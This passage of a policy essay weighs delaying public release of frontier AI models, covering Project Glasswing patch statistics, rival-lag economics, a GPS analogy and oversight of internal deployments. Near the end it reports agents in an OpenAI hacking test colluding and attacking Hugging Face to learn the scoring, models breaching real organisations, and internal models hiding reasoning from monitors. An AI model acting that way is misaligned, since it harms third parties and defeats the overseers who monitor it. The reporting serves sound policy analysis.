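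She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed restricting dangerous models indefinitely. She thinks that would fail and would require increasingly invasive surveillance. She would rather slow the spread a little and use the time to strengthen defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued for reducing the harm an AI ability does once it has spread, as well as limiting its spread.

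The buffer is useful only if someone recognises the ability early and defenders can act on the warning. Toner admits that either condition could fail, because a new technique might suddenly make existing public models much better at hacking, or infrastructure companies might take too long to change their practices. She thinks the chances of adapting would be poor if several threats arrived within a few years. She also limits the argument to people misusing AI, and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

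She suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying wide release, as companies already do, and by forecasting abilities earlier, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps novices. Better forecasts would give society more time without anyone having to withhold a model. Many of the preparations she lists, such as training infrastructure staff and planning for recovery after an attack, don't require access to the withheld model.

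### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried a narrower version of this idea on 7 April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and simulate attacks to test their defences. Some had already been using the model for several weeks.

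Partners used the model through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to publish within 90 days what it had learned.

On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In August it created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers (ThaiCERT, *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, 2026).

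In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider programme with three levels of access. Existing partners moved to the least restricted level, for which Anthropic and the US government vet applicants together. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) describes a test of the levels that gave Claude Opus 5.5, a model on general sale, five attempts at each of ten simulated hacking challenges. Without special access, the safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. At the defensive level, they blocked 46 of the 50 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. At the level for authorised penetration testing, they blocked nothing and the model completed 34 of 50, about as many as it would have without safeguards. Anthropic expects to answer applications within a few days for the defensive level and a few weeks for penetration testing.

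### Flaws found and flaws fixed

After a month, most partners had each used the model to find hundreds of serious flaws (rated high or critical), according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Another flaw, in an encryption library called wolfSSL that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker build a convincing fake of a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed it.

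Repairs have been much slower. In October Anthropic announced that partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and that its own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October (CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*). More than 33,000 of these flaws were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that just over 9,300 patches had been released.

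These figures came from only 33 organisations, which classified their findings differently, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times as large. The open-source figures are easier to track over time because Anthropic (2026) publishes them on a dashboard. A message on the Openwall security mailing list records the dashboard's totals for May.

| Flaws | Found or reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
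|---|---|---|---|
| Partners' and Anthropic's findings, announced in October | At least 134,500 verified | Over 9,300 patches | About 7% |
| Open-source projects, 22 May | 1,596 reported | 97 | 6% |
| Open-source projects, 2 November | 5,087 reported | 629 | 12% |

Maintainers fixed 532 of the open-source flaws in the 5.4 months between the two dates, or about 99 a month. Anthropic reported new ones more than six times as fast. Even if it stopped reporting, clearing the backlog at that pace would take almost four years:

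(5,087 − 629) ÷ 99 ≈ 45 months

This probably overstates the problem, because many reports may not need a fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. By November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, rejecting 19 and rating the other six as low severity, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Even if only a quarter of the backlog needed fixing, the work would take about 11 months.

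Maintainers also seem to fix the worst flaws first. By 22 May they had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, or 14%, compared with about 2% of the rest. The total number of fixes therefore understates how much the danger has fallen, but most of the serious flaws were still open.

In his VulnCheck analysis, Patrick Garrity counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September, using the individual entries in Anthropic's infrequently updated public ledger. But he also found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, so the ledger is probably incomplete and the dashboard's 629 is the better figure. He found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442, and questions whether the flaws were as dangerous as Anthropic claimed. The low number could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time.

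Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic withholds the details of most flaws until maintainers have had time to repair them. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that the company was asking people to trust it (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). This secrecy is normal for unrepaired flaws, but it makes it harder to judge whether the delay is worthwhile.

### Why finding flaws faster is not enough

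It takes people time to verify a flaw, write a patch that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. Several open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, told Anthropic that they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Better access to the model would not help them much unless the model also wrote reliable patches or Anthropic paid for more staff.

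Companies that repair their own code patch flaws faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that Google patched 62 Chrome flaws that an unreleased Claude model had found. Anthropic ran the model itself and sent Google the results, so a developer can use a withheld model to help defenders without giving them access to it.

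The Opus 4.7 result weakens the case for a long delay. If a public model can find thousands of flaws that companies can fix, defenders could make a lot of progress before they needed the withheld model. The withheld model is most useful for finding the flaws that weaker models miss and working out which ones an attacker could exploit.

### OpenAI's case for wider access

OpenAI has given many more defenders access. It started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and expanded it in April to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes how defenders verify their identity to get models that refuse fewer security requests. Those in the highest tiers could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for security work, which can analyse compiled programs without their source code. In May OpenAI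 added a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

OpenAI argues that no company should decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, told CNN that access should not go only to the largest and richest companies (Gold, in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). OpenAI opened the programme to vetted federal, state and local agencies, which go through the same checks as commercial customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

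OpenAI also says that Codex Security, its tool for finding and repairing flaws, has contributed to more than 3,000 fixes of serious flaws. That figure isn't directly comparable with Glasswing's open-source figures, because it covers a different group of projects and doesn't include how many flaws the tool found.

Wider access makes it more likely that an attacker gets through the vetting. OpenAI accepts more of that risk, although it still limits its most permissive models to vetted users and may restrict customers whose activity it can't see. Anthropic's approach is safer if a rival model is many months away, but OpenAI's looks better if attackers will soon have a comparable model anyway. Anthropic expected other companies to reach Mythos's level within 6 to 12 months of June. Anthropic's October programme, with identity checks and several levels of access, looks a lot like OpenAI's.

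Government tests of these models provide little evidence of how much they help defenders. OpenAI gave CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to test its abilities and safeguards. But the UK institute's two simulated attacks, which Mythos Preview was the first model to complete, measure how well a model can attack, and a government agency also needs to know how quickly it can repair its own systems.

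### Who is left out

Glasswing had about 200 partners after its June expansion, but Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools. Small firms benefit indirectly when Microsoft or Google repairs software they use, but this doesn't help with code they wrote themselves or with old equipment whose manufacturer no longer issues updates.

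Patches can also expose organisations that are slow to install them, since attackers can work back from a fix to the flaw, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. A hospital that updates its computers twice a year may therefore be worse off for a while after defenders find and patch a flaw.

Allied countries have less reliable access than American organisations. The June order cut foreign customers off from Mythos 5, and RUSI argues that such restrictions push other governments towards building their own models or relying on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems has announced plans for a sovereign frontier model. An ally that loses access also loses its head start over attackers, who may be waiting for the same open-weight model as attackers elsewhere.

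### A rough minimum delay

Repair times give a rough idea of how long the head start needs to be. Most Glasswing partners found hundreds of serious flaws within a month, and Anthropic reported that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. Industry convention gives developers 90 days before a flaw becomes public. If they finish a patch sooner, users get about 45 days to install it before the details come out.

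| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Search the code | 30 days | 30 days |
| Write and release a patch | 14 days | 90 days |
| Let users install it | 45 days | 45 days |
| Total | 89 days, about 3 months | 165 days, about 5½ months |

A three-month delay is therefore close to the minimum for organisations that can start at once and patch quickly. The two-week average is probably too low, because most of the reported flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic calculated it, and the slowest repairs were yet to come. The 45 days are a convention, and many users take longer. Neither case includes the open-source backlog, for which even the optimistic estimate was 11 months.

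Starting in January 2027, Anthropic plans to give maintainers only 30 days before it publishes serious flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). If patching took those 30 days, the total would be 105 days. But a shorter deadline doesn't make an overstretched maintainer work faster, so some details could become public before a patch exists.

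By Anthropic's account, open-weight models reached roughly Mythos-level hacking ability with GLM-5.3, announced on 14 August, 129 days after Glasswing began. That was enough time for the fast case but not the slow one. The power, water and healthcare organisations that joined on 2 June had 73 days, less than the fast case requires. Epoch AI's comparison implies that open models took longer to catch up, which would have given defenders more time. To protect more organisations with the same delay, a developer would have to vet and admit them sooner.

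### Biology

A software company can patch millions of computers overnight, but nobody can immunise millions of people that quickly. Britain authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was far faster than for any earlier vaccine, and vaccinating most people took much longer. The vaccine's developers also knew which virus they faced, while defenders preparing for an engineered pathogen might not.

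Toner's suggestions for biology therefore rely less on a single fix. They include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring, and developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens. She says she is not a biosecurity expert and offers them only as examples. Screening and stockpiling could begin now without a frontier model. A withheld model might speed up the search for drugs, but people would still have to run trials and build factories.

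Even 11 months is twice as long as the slow case for software. If a developer released a biologically dangerous model after a delay of a few months, most of the defences it was relying on would not exist yet. In 2025, Toner thought models were already close enough to helping novices create known pathogens that preparations should begin. If she was right, the buffer for biology started then and has already run longer than the whole software estimate.

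## How long a delay can hold

Software defenders need a head start of about three to five and a half months, and they will get it only if nobody ends the delay early. The developer can start selling the withheld model. Customers can buy an equally good model from a rival, which ends the delay for them whatever the developer does. A government that ordered or requested the delay can change its mind. A delay is stable if none of them gains by ending it.

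### A simple model

The model below comes from no published source, and it describes a much tidier industry than the real one. Let F(t) be the ability of the withheld model in month t, L the delay in months, and R the rival lag. The public model is then as good as the withheld model was L months ago, and the best rival's model is as good as the withheld model was R months ago:

withheld model = F(t)

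public model = F(t − L)

best rival = F(t − R)

Suppose the rival sells its model as soon as it works. While the delay L is shorter than the rival's lag R, the developer's public model is the best one on sale. Once L is longer than R, the rival's model is better, and customers who care about quality have a reason to switch. Heron's rival, for example, had a lag of four months against a delay of six, so it was selling a model two months ahead of the developer's public model.

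If progress is steady, the developer's advantage over the rival lasts about R months, however long it withholds the model. Extending the delay beyond R months loses customers and prevents very little misuse, because anyone who wants the dangerous ability can get it from the rival.

A leader can delay longer if its rivals also hold their models back. Suppose two companies are one month apart and both wait three months before selling. The follower's customers get each ability four months after the leader first had it, so the leader can wait three months and still sell the best model. But the follower can win customers by cutting its own delay to one month, and the leader can win them back by cutting its delay to less than two. Each then has a reason to cut again, until the follower sells its best model immediately and the leader waits less than a month. A delay longer than the gap between the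 companies is therefore stable only if something stops the follower from making the first cut, such as a law, an enforceable agreement or a shared fear of what the models could do.

### When rivals copy the public model

The public model can itself shorten R, since rivals distil it and use it as a programming assistant. Let R₀ be the lag of a rival that makes no use of the public model, and let c be the number of months by which a copier trails the public model. The copier is then L + c months behind the withheld model, unless it could do better alone:

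R = R₀ or L + c, whichever is smaller

Epoch AI's average lag of four months between open-weight and closed models is a reasonable value for c. Nobody has measured R₀, so the 12 months in this example is a guess:

| Delay (L) | Rival lag (R) | Public model's lead over the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 8 months | 12 months | 4 months |
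| 10 months | 12 months | 2 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | None |
| 14 months | 12 months | Rival ahead by 2 months |

For the first eight months, each extra month of delay adds a month to the developer's lead over the rival, and customers see no better model elsewhere. Between eight and 12 months, further delay no longer slows the rival, but it does let the rival's model get closer to the developer's public one. After 12 months, customers start to leave.

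L in the formula is the shortest delay among the leading developers, since copiers can switch to whichever public model is best.

### The model with current figures

Epoch's index of general ability has been rising by about 15 points a year. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimate that the length of task AI models can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person, doubles about every four months. The two trends give:

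gap in index points = 15 × L ÷ 12

ratio of task lengths = 2^(L ÷ 4)

| Delay | Capability gap | Task length, withheld model compared with public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.25 points | 1.2 times |
| 4 months | 5 points | 2 times |
| 6 months | 7.5 points | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 15 points | 8 times |
| 24 months | 30 points | 64 times |

If the public model could do jobs that take an expert one day, then with a four-month delay the withheld model could do two-day jobs, and with a 12-month delay, eight-day jobs. The last row is much less certain than the others because it extends the trend well past the longest tasks researchers can reliably test.

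The effect on customers depends on the rival lag, R. The next table fixes the delay at six months. Two months is a generous estimate of the lag for another leading American lab, given how soon GPT-5.5 followed Mythos Preview. Six months is roughly the lag for the best Chinese open-weight models, and 12 to 24 months is the American lead that Anthropic thinks possible.

| Rival lag | Public model compared with the rival's | Withheld model compared with the rival's |
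|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5 points behind | 2.5 points ahead |
| 6 months | Level | 7.5 points ahead |
| 12 months | 7.5 points ahead | 15 points ahead |
| 24 months | 22.5 points ahead | 30 points ahead |

If one American company waited six months and its competitors did not, it would be selling a model five points worse than its closest competitor's. That is more than half the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and business customers would notice.

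### If the withheld model speeds up research

So far, F has risen at a steady pace. If the withheld model speeds up its developer's research, a fixed delay lets the gap grow, as in the Heron example. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, so applying its ratios to Epoch's 15 points a year is only an illustration:

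| Speed of research | Gap after a 4-month delay | Gap after a 12-month delay | Delay that keeps the gap at 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (15 points a year) | 5 points | 15 points | 4 months |
| 1.5 | 7.5 points | 22.5 points | 2.7 months |
| 1.9 | 9.5 points | 28.5 points | 2.1 months |
| 2.8 | 14 points | 42 points | 1.4 months |

If the pace rises once and then stays constant, the gap grows to a new level and stays there. If each model makes research faster than the last one did, the gap keeps growing. For example, if the pace doubled every year, a four-month delay would leave a gap of 5 points at first, about 10 points after one year and about 20 after two.

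Faster research also affects R. Suppose a rival starts six months, or 7.5 points, behind and keeps to the old pace while the developer moves 1.9 times as fast. After a year the developer has gained 28.5 points and the rival 15, so the rival is 21 points behind. Its model is as good as the developer's was almost nine months ago, and at its own pace it would need about 17 months to reach the developer's current level. The developer could wait almost nine months without losing customers, compared with six at the start, and the public would be up to 21 points behind. If the rival speeds up just as much, the lag stays at six months, but six months now equals about 14 points.

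The evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI development comes mostly from Anthropic. METR spent about 11 weeks, from August to October, examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. It was confident that Anthropic's faster progress did not come from a faster increase in training compute, and it attributed most of the speedup to AI. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

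In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased internal models are included. If the gap between internal and public models were growing, outsiders would likewise see no clear acceleration.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a company meets it when its models improve twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI contributed much, and the change is plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this report, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had crossed it, based on the models it expected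 to build. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier the company had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

There is good reason to doubt the size of the effect. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's estimate covers "well specified tasks" and that its team had some internal disagreements. Much research consists of deciding what to try, which benchmarks measure poorly. The productivity figure came from interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system. If staff really are 12 times as productive while progress is only 1.9 times as fast, most of the productivity gain is lost before it produces better models.

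METR saw no significant bottlenecks, but Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published version. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes the work harder to check and argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

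Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and told investors that each Claude model helps build the next. The figures in its filing measure activity more than progress. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September, and that the company's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

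Anthropic has therefore probably sped up somewhat, since even the bottom of METR's range is 1.5. There is much less evidence that the speedup will compound, and METR studied only one company. If OpenAI and Google have sped up by a similar amount, R in months has hardly changed.

### What a delay costs

Some customers leave before L passes R because the rival is cheaper. Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Open models handled more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August, up from 13% in April, yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese labs had more than 45% of weekly volume by April, the Manhattan Institute paper reports. High-volume,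 low-cost work moves to open models quickly, while customers who pay for quality have mostly stayed.

Other customers stay even when a better model is available. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investor analysis from June, estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, but argues that companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so deeply into their software processes that switching models would not displace it. That might give a developer a few months beyond R. It protects prices less, since customers can threaten to leave. Patience (2026) writes in *Edition 15* that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price."

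Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, shows how much money is at stake. The company warned investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*). Customers mostly pay according to use, so they can cut their spending at once (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*). Five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers have no long-term contract (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*).

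Yeni Şafak also reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. If so, Anthropic depends heavily on regular releases, but a delay would cost it less than 80% of its revenue, because many customers who move to the newest Claude would have kept paying for the previous one if nothing better were on sale.

Anthropic's third quarter gives a rough idea of what happens when a developer's public models fall behind competitors'. Its revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, but by only 47% in the third, to $17 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi links the slowdown partly to customers disliking several versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's new Astra model impressed them, but also mentions complaints about Anthropic's data retention and the usual summer lull. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s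 financials are surprisingly strong* suggests demand for Claude Code may be close to saturation. Whatever the cause, revenue kept growing, so a few months of weaker models did not drive most customers away.

But Anthropic has made commitments that depend on fast growth. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that it has agreed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Understanding AI calculates that the company needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup this spending. Anthropic can cancel some contracts, including one with SpaceX from 2027 on 90 days' notice, but it must pay for others whether or not it uses the computing.

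Francis proposes that the government share the cost of training while commercial models stagnate. In the simple model, the delay for a public model that never improves grows by one month every month. If the public model starts two months behind the withheld model and the rival stays six months behind, the rival overtakes the public model after four months. A subsidy would then have to replace lost revenue as well as pay for training.

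Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Francis says research and training can take more than half of a lab's computing costs.

| What the subsidy would cover | Calculation | Rough cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training at the pace of early 2026 | Half of $8.95 billion, twice a year | $9 billion |
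| All revenue from models under six months old | 80% of $17 billion, four times a year | $54 billion |
| Commitments due in the next 12 months | Stated in the prospectus | $70 billion |

The first figure is probably too low, because Anthropic's spending on computing is rising fast. The second is an upper estimate of lost sales at the current level, since many customers would accept an older model. Even $9 billion a year is 45 times the maximum value of the Pentagon's 2025 contract with Anthropic. A government that wanted every leading lab to withhold its models would have to pay several companies.

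A company could pay for a shorter delay itself. Anthropic, for example, has the money and the voting structure to withhold a model for a year. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised roughly $105 billion more by selling shares in November. Together that is more than three times its commitments due within a year. Its seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so other shareholders cannot force a release. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). It is less clear whether Anthropic would accept losing its position to OpenAI.

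### GPS and its deliberate errors

The US government has deliberately given the public a worse version of a technology before, in satellite navigation. GPS satellites broadcast the exact time, and a receiver uses each signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite. The signal travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a timing error of 100 nanoseconds changes the calculated distance by about 30 metres.

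Early tests showed that civilian GPS receivers were much more accurate than the military had expected. From 1990, the satellites therefore varied the timing of their signals under a policy called Selective Availability, and military receivers used secret keys to remove the error. Civilian receivers were accurate to about 100 metres 95% of the time. Without the added error, they would have been accurate to roughly 10 to 20 metres. The government suspended the policy for much of the Gulf War of 1991, because the army was short of military receivers and had issued civilian ones to its troops.

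Civilians soon found a way around the error. In differential GPS, a station at a precisely known location measures its distance from a satellite and compares it with the true distance. If the station measures 20,200,042 metres and the true distance is 20,200,000, it broadcasts a correction of 42 metres, and nearby receivers subtract it. Receivers within a few hundred kilometres of each other have almost the same error, so the corrections let them find their position to within a few metres. The US government, which had added the error, also paid for a network of these stations, which the Coast Guard ran for ships.

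In 1996 President Clinton announced that he intended to end Selective Availability, the deliberate degrading of the civilian GPS signal, within a decade, and he did so in May 2000. By then the military had shown it could deny the civilian signal in a particular region instead of degrading it worldwide. Officials expected little harm to national security and large benefits for civilian industry. Europe was also planning its own system, and a more accurate American signal made GPS more attractive. In 2007 the government decided to leave the feature out of its next generation of satellites.

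Selective Availability, the deliberate error in civilian GPS signals, lasted ten years partly because civilians had no real alternative. Russia's GLONASS satellites had no deliberate error, but Russia let the system decay in the 1990s. Taxpayers also paid for GPS, so the government lost no sales by making it worse. An AI company's customers, however, can switch to a competitor that is weeks behind.

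The GPS workaround does not carry over to AI either. Differential GPS was possible because surveyors knew a station's exact location, so the station could measure the error in the signal. Users of a public AI model have no such reference for what the withheld model would have answered, so they need a better model to get the withheld model's abilities. The GPS error also stayed about the same size for a decade, whereas a fixed delay in AI can leave a growing gap between the public and withheld models. The government could stop degrading the civilian signal because it had found a more precise way to keep the signal from an enemy. The nearest equivalent in AI is to sell a strong model with safeguards that block dangerous requests, but people get past those safeguards fairly often.

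### Weeks, months or years

A delay of a few weeks needs almost no outside support. Companies already take that long to test a model, and a close competitor usually needs about as long to catch up. One company acting alone can probably extend the delay to about two months. Anthropic released Fable 5, its first Mythos-level model for the public, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 had been available for more than six of those weeks.

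A delay of up to about six months could hold if every leading American developer waited, either at the government's request or under an agreement that antitrust law allowed. Chinese open-weight models set that limit, which would lengthen if copying became much harder or China got fewer chips. If other American labs delayed for less time, the arrangement would fail, since each lab would gain customers by selling first.

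A developer can withhold a single dangerous ability for longer without losing much business, because most customers do not buy a model to break into computers. The delay works only until somebody else releases the same ability. By Anthropic's account, that took about four months for hacking at roughly the level of Mythos Preview.

A delay can last for years only if rivals are years behind. Anthropic projects that chip controls and defences against distillation could create a lead of two years at most. An agreement that included China would allow a longer delay, because companies would then have no foreign competitor to fear. In either case, somebody would have to replace the revenue lost by withholding the newest models.

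The other way a delay could last years is if one developer pulled far ahead because its withheld model sped up its research and its rivals had nothing comparable. It could then sell a public model slightly better than anyone else's and keep its best model to itself. Customers would have no better option and the developer would need no subsidy, so the arrangement could last without a law or an agreement. It would end if someone stole the weights or training methods, or if a second company achieved the same speed-up.

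All of this assumes the developer keeps training. According to the prospectus, Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. A company that stops improving its withheld model while its rivals continue loses about a month of its lead each month, and the longest delay its customers will accept shrinks at the same rate.

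## Safety and oversight of models the public cannot see

A company can use a model internally every day for years without releasing it to customers. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. A model in internal use may also be able to read the company's code, change it and start training runs. Withholding the model from the public does little to prevent harm it might cause on its own or misuse by the people who control it.

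### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, when some attacked Hugging Face. According to Mills, the models were unreleased. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

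The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI then paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so engineers could work on security, its president Greg Brockman said in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

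Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents. It disclosed in July that three models had breached real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Opus 4.7 was on general sale, Mythos 5 was available only to vetted users, and the third model was purely internal. Withholding a model evidently did not prevent this kind of accident. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company's responsibility "covers how we use models ourselves".

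Defenders of withholding can reply that a developer can shut down an internal model without cutting off any customers. A classified project could also run its model on computers with no outside connection, as Aschenbrenner proposed, which would make an attack on an outside company much harder. But isolation would not stop a model from damaging the project. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a misaligned model (one pursuing goals its developer did not intend) could distort safety research, plant flaws in code or corrupt its successor's training data. Staff would have to notice the damage, but Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them.

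### What the law requires

Most AI laws focus on products that companies sell. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. They found that "deploy" could usually be read to include a company's own use of a model. Kwon and Casper examined four of the main frameworks as they stood in January 2026 and were less reassured:

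| Framework | Internal use | What regulators learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Apparently covered, except for systems built solely for scientific research | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents | The company decides which changes are big enough to need a new assessment |
| California's SB 53 | Covered, but terms such as "extensively" have no definition | Quarterly risk summaries; incidents within 15 days | No register of developers and no independent check |
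| New York's RAISE Act | Covered, with the same undefined terms | Quarterly risk summaries; incidents within 72 hours | No whistleblower protection and no independent check |
| Proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Enforcement begins only with outside release | Code, data and weights on request | Officials must already know which company to investigate |

Reports can also be out of date. Anthropic's latest unreleased models came so close together that a quarterly summary could describe one that staff had already replaced. Companies can also change an internal model gradually, without the release that would normally prompt a new assessment.

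Regulators have few ways to learn about a model that the public cannot use. When a company sells a model, customers complain, journalists investigate and competitors run their own tests. Outsiders could not have found Fable 5's jailbreak or complained about its silent downgrades if Anthropic had not released the model.

### Disclosure and cleared evaluators

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on their internal models under four headings:

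- **Capabilities:** scores on a few tests relevant to AI research, and how far the model has pulled ahead of public ones.
- **Usage:** what the model does, how long it works without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety measures:** how the company monitors the model, and whether it has tried to train the model to fool that monitoring.
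- **Governance:** who has access, which uses the company forbids, and what it will do if the model behaves badly.

Charnock and colleagues suggest updating the test scores at every major change to the model, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. Some of this information would be useful to competitors. For example, a company that saw a rival shift most of its chips to internal research might hurry to do the same. The researchers therefore suggest publishing only summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outside experts.

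David Rein, an outside expert from METR, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had missed. In September Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI made the same commitment. thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect intellectual property.

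A classified project could use the same approach with evaluators who hold security clearances. They might see more than METR did, since the project could share secrets without losing them to a competitor. But they could publish only what officials had cleared. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from METR's published report, and an evaluator on a classified project might be unable even to tell the public that something was missing.

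The 2009 executive order on classification forbids officials from using secrecy to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. An evaluator who suspected this would normally have to complain to an inspector general or Congress instead of the press. Congress could then cut the project's funding or change the law, so some oversight would remain. However, scientists without security clearances could not repeat the tests or dispute the results. Many of the best candidates for evaluation work are foreign and would not qualify for a clearance. Britain's AI Security Institute would need special permission to test a classified American model.

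Officials could limit the damage by classifying the weights and the details of dangerous tests but letting evaluators publish their overall verdict. The public would still have to trust the verdict, but they would know who reached it and whether the project ignored it.

### Who controls the strongest model

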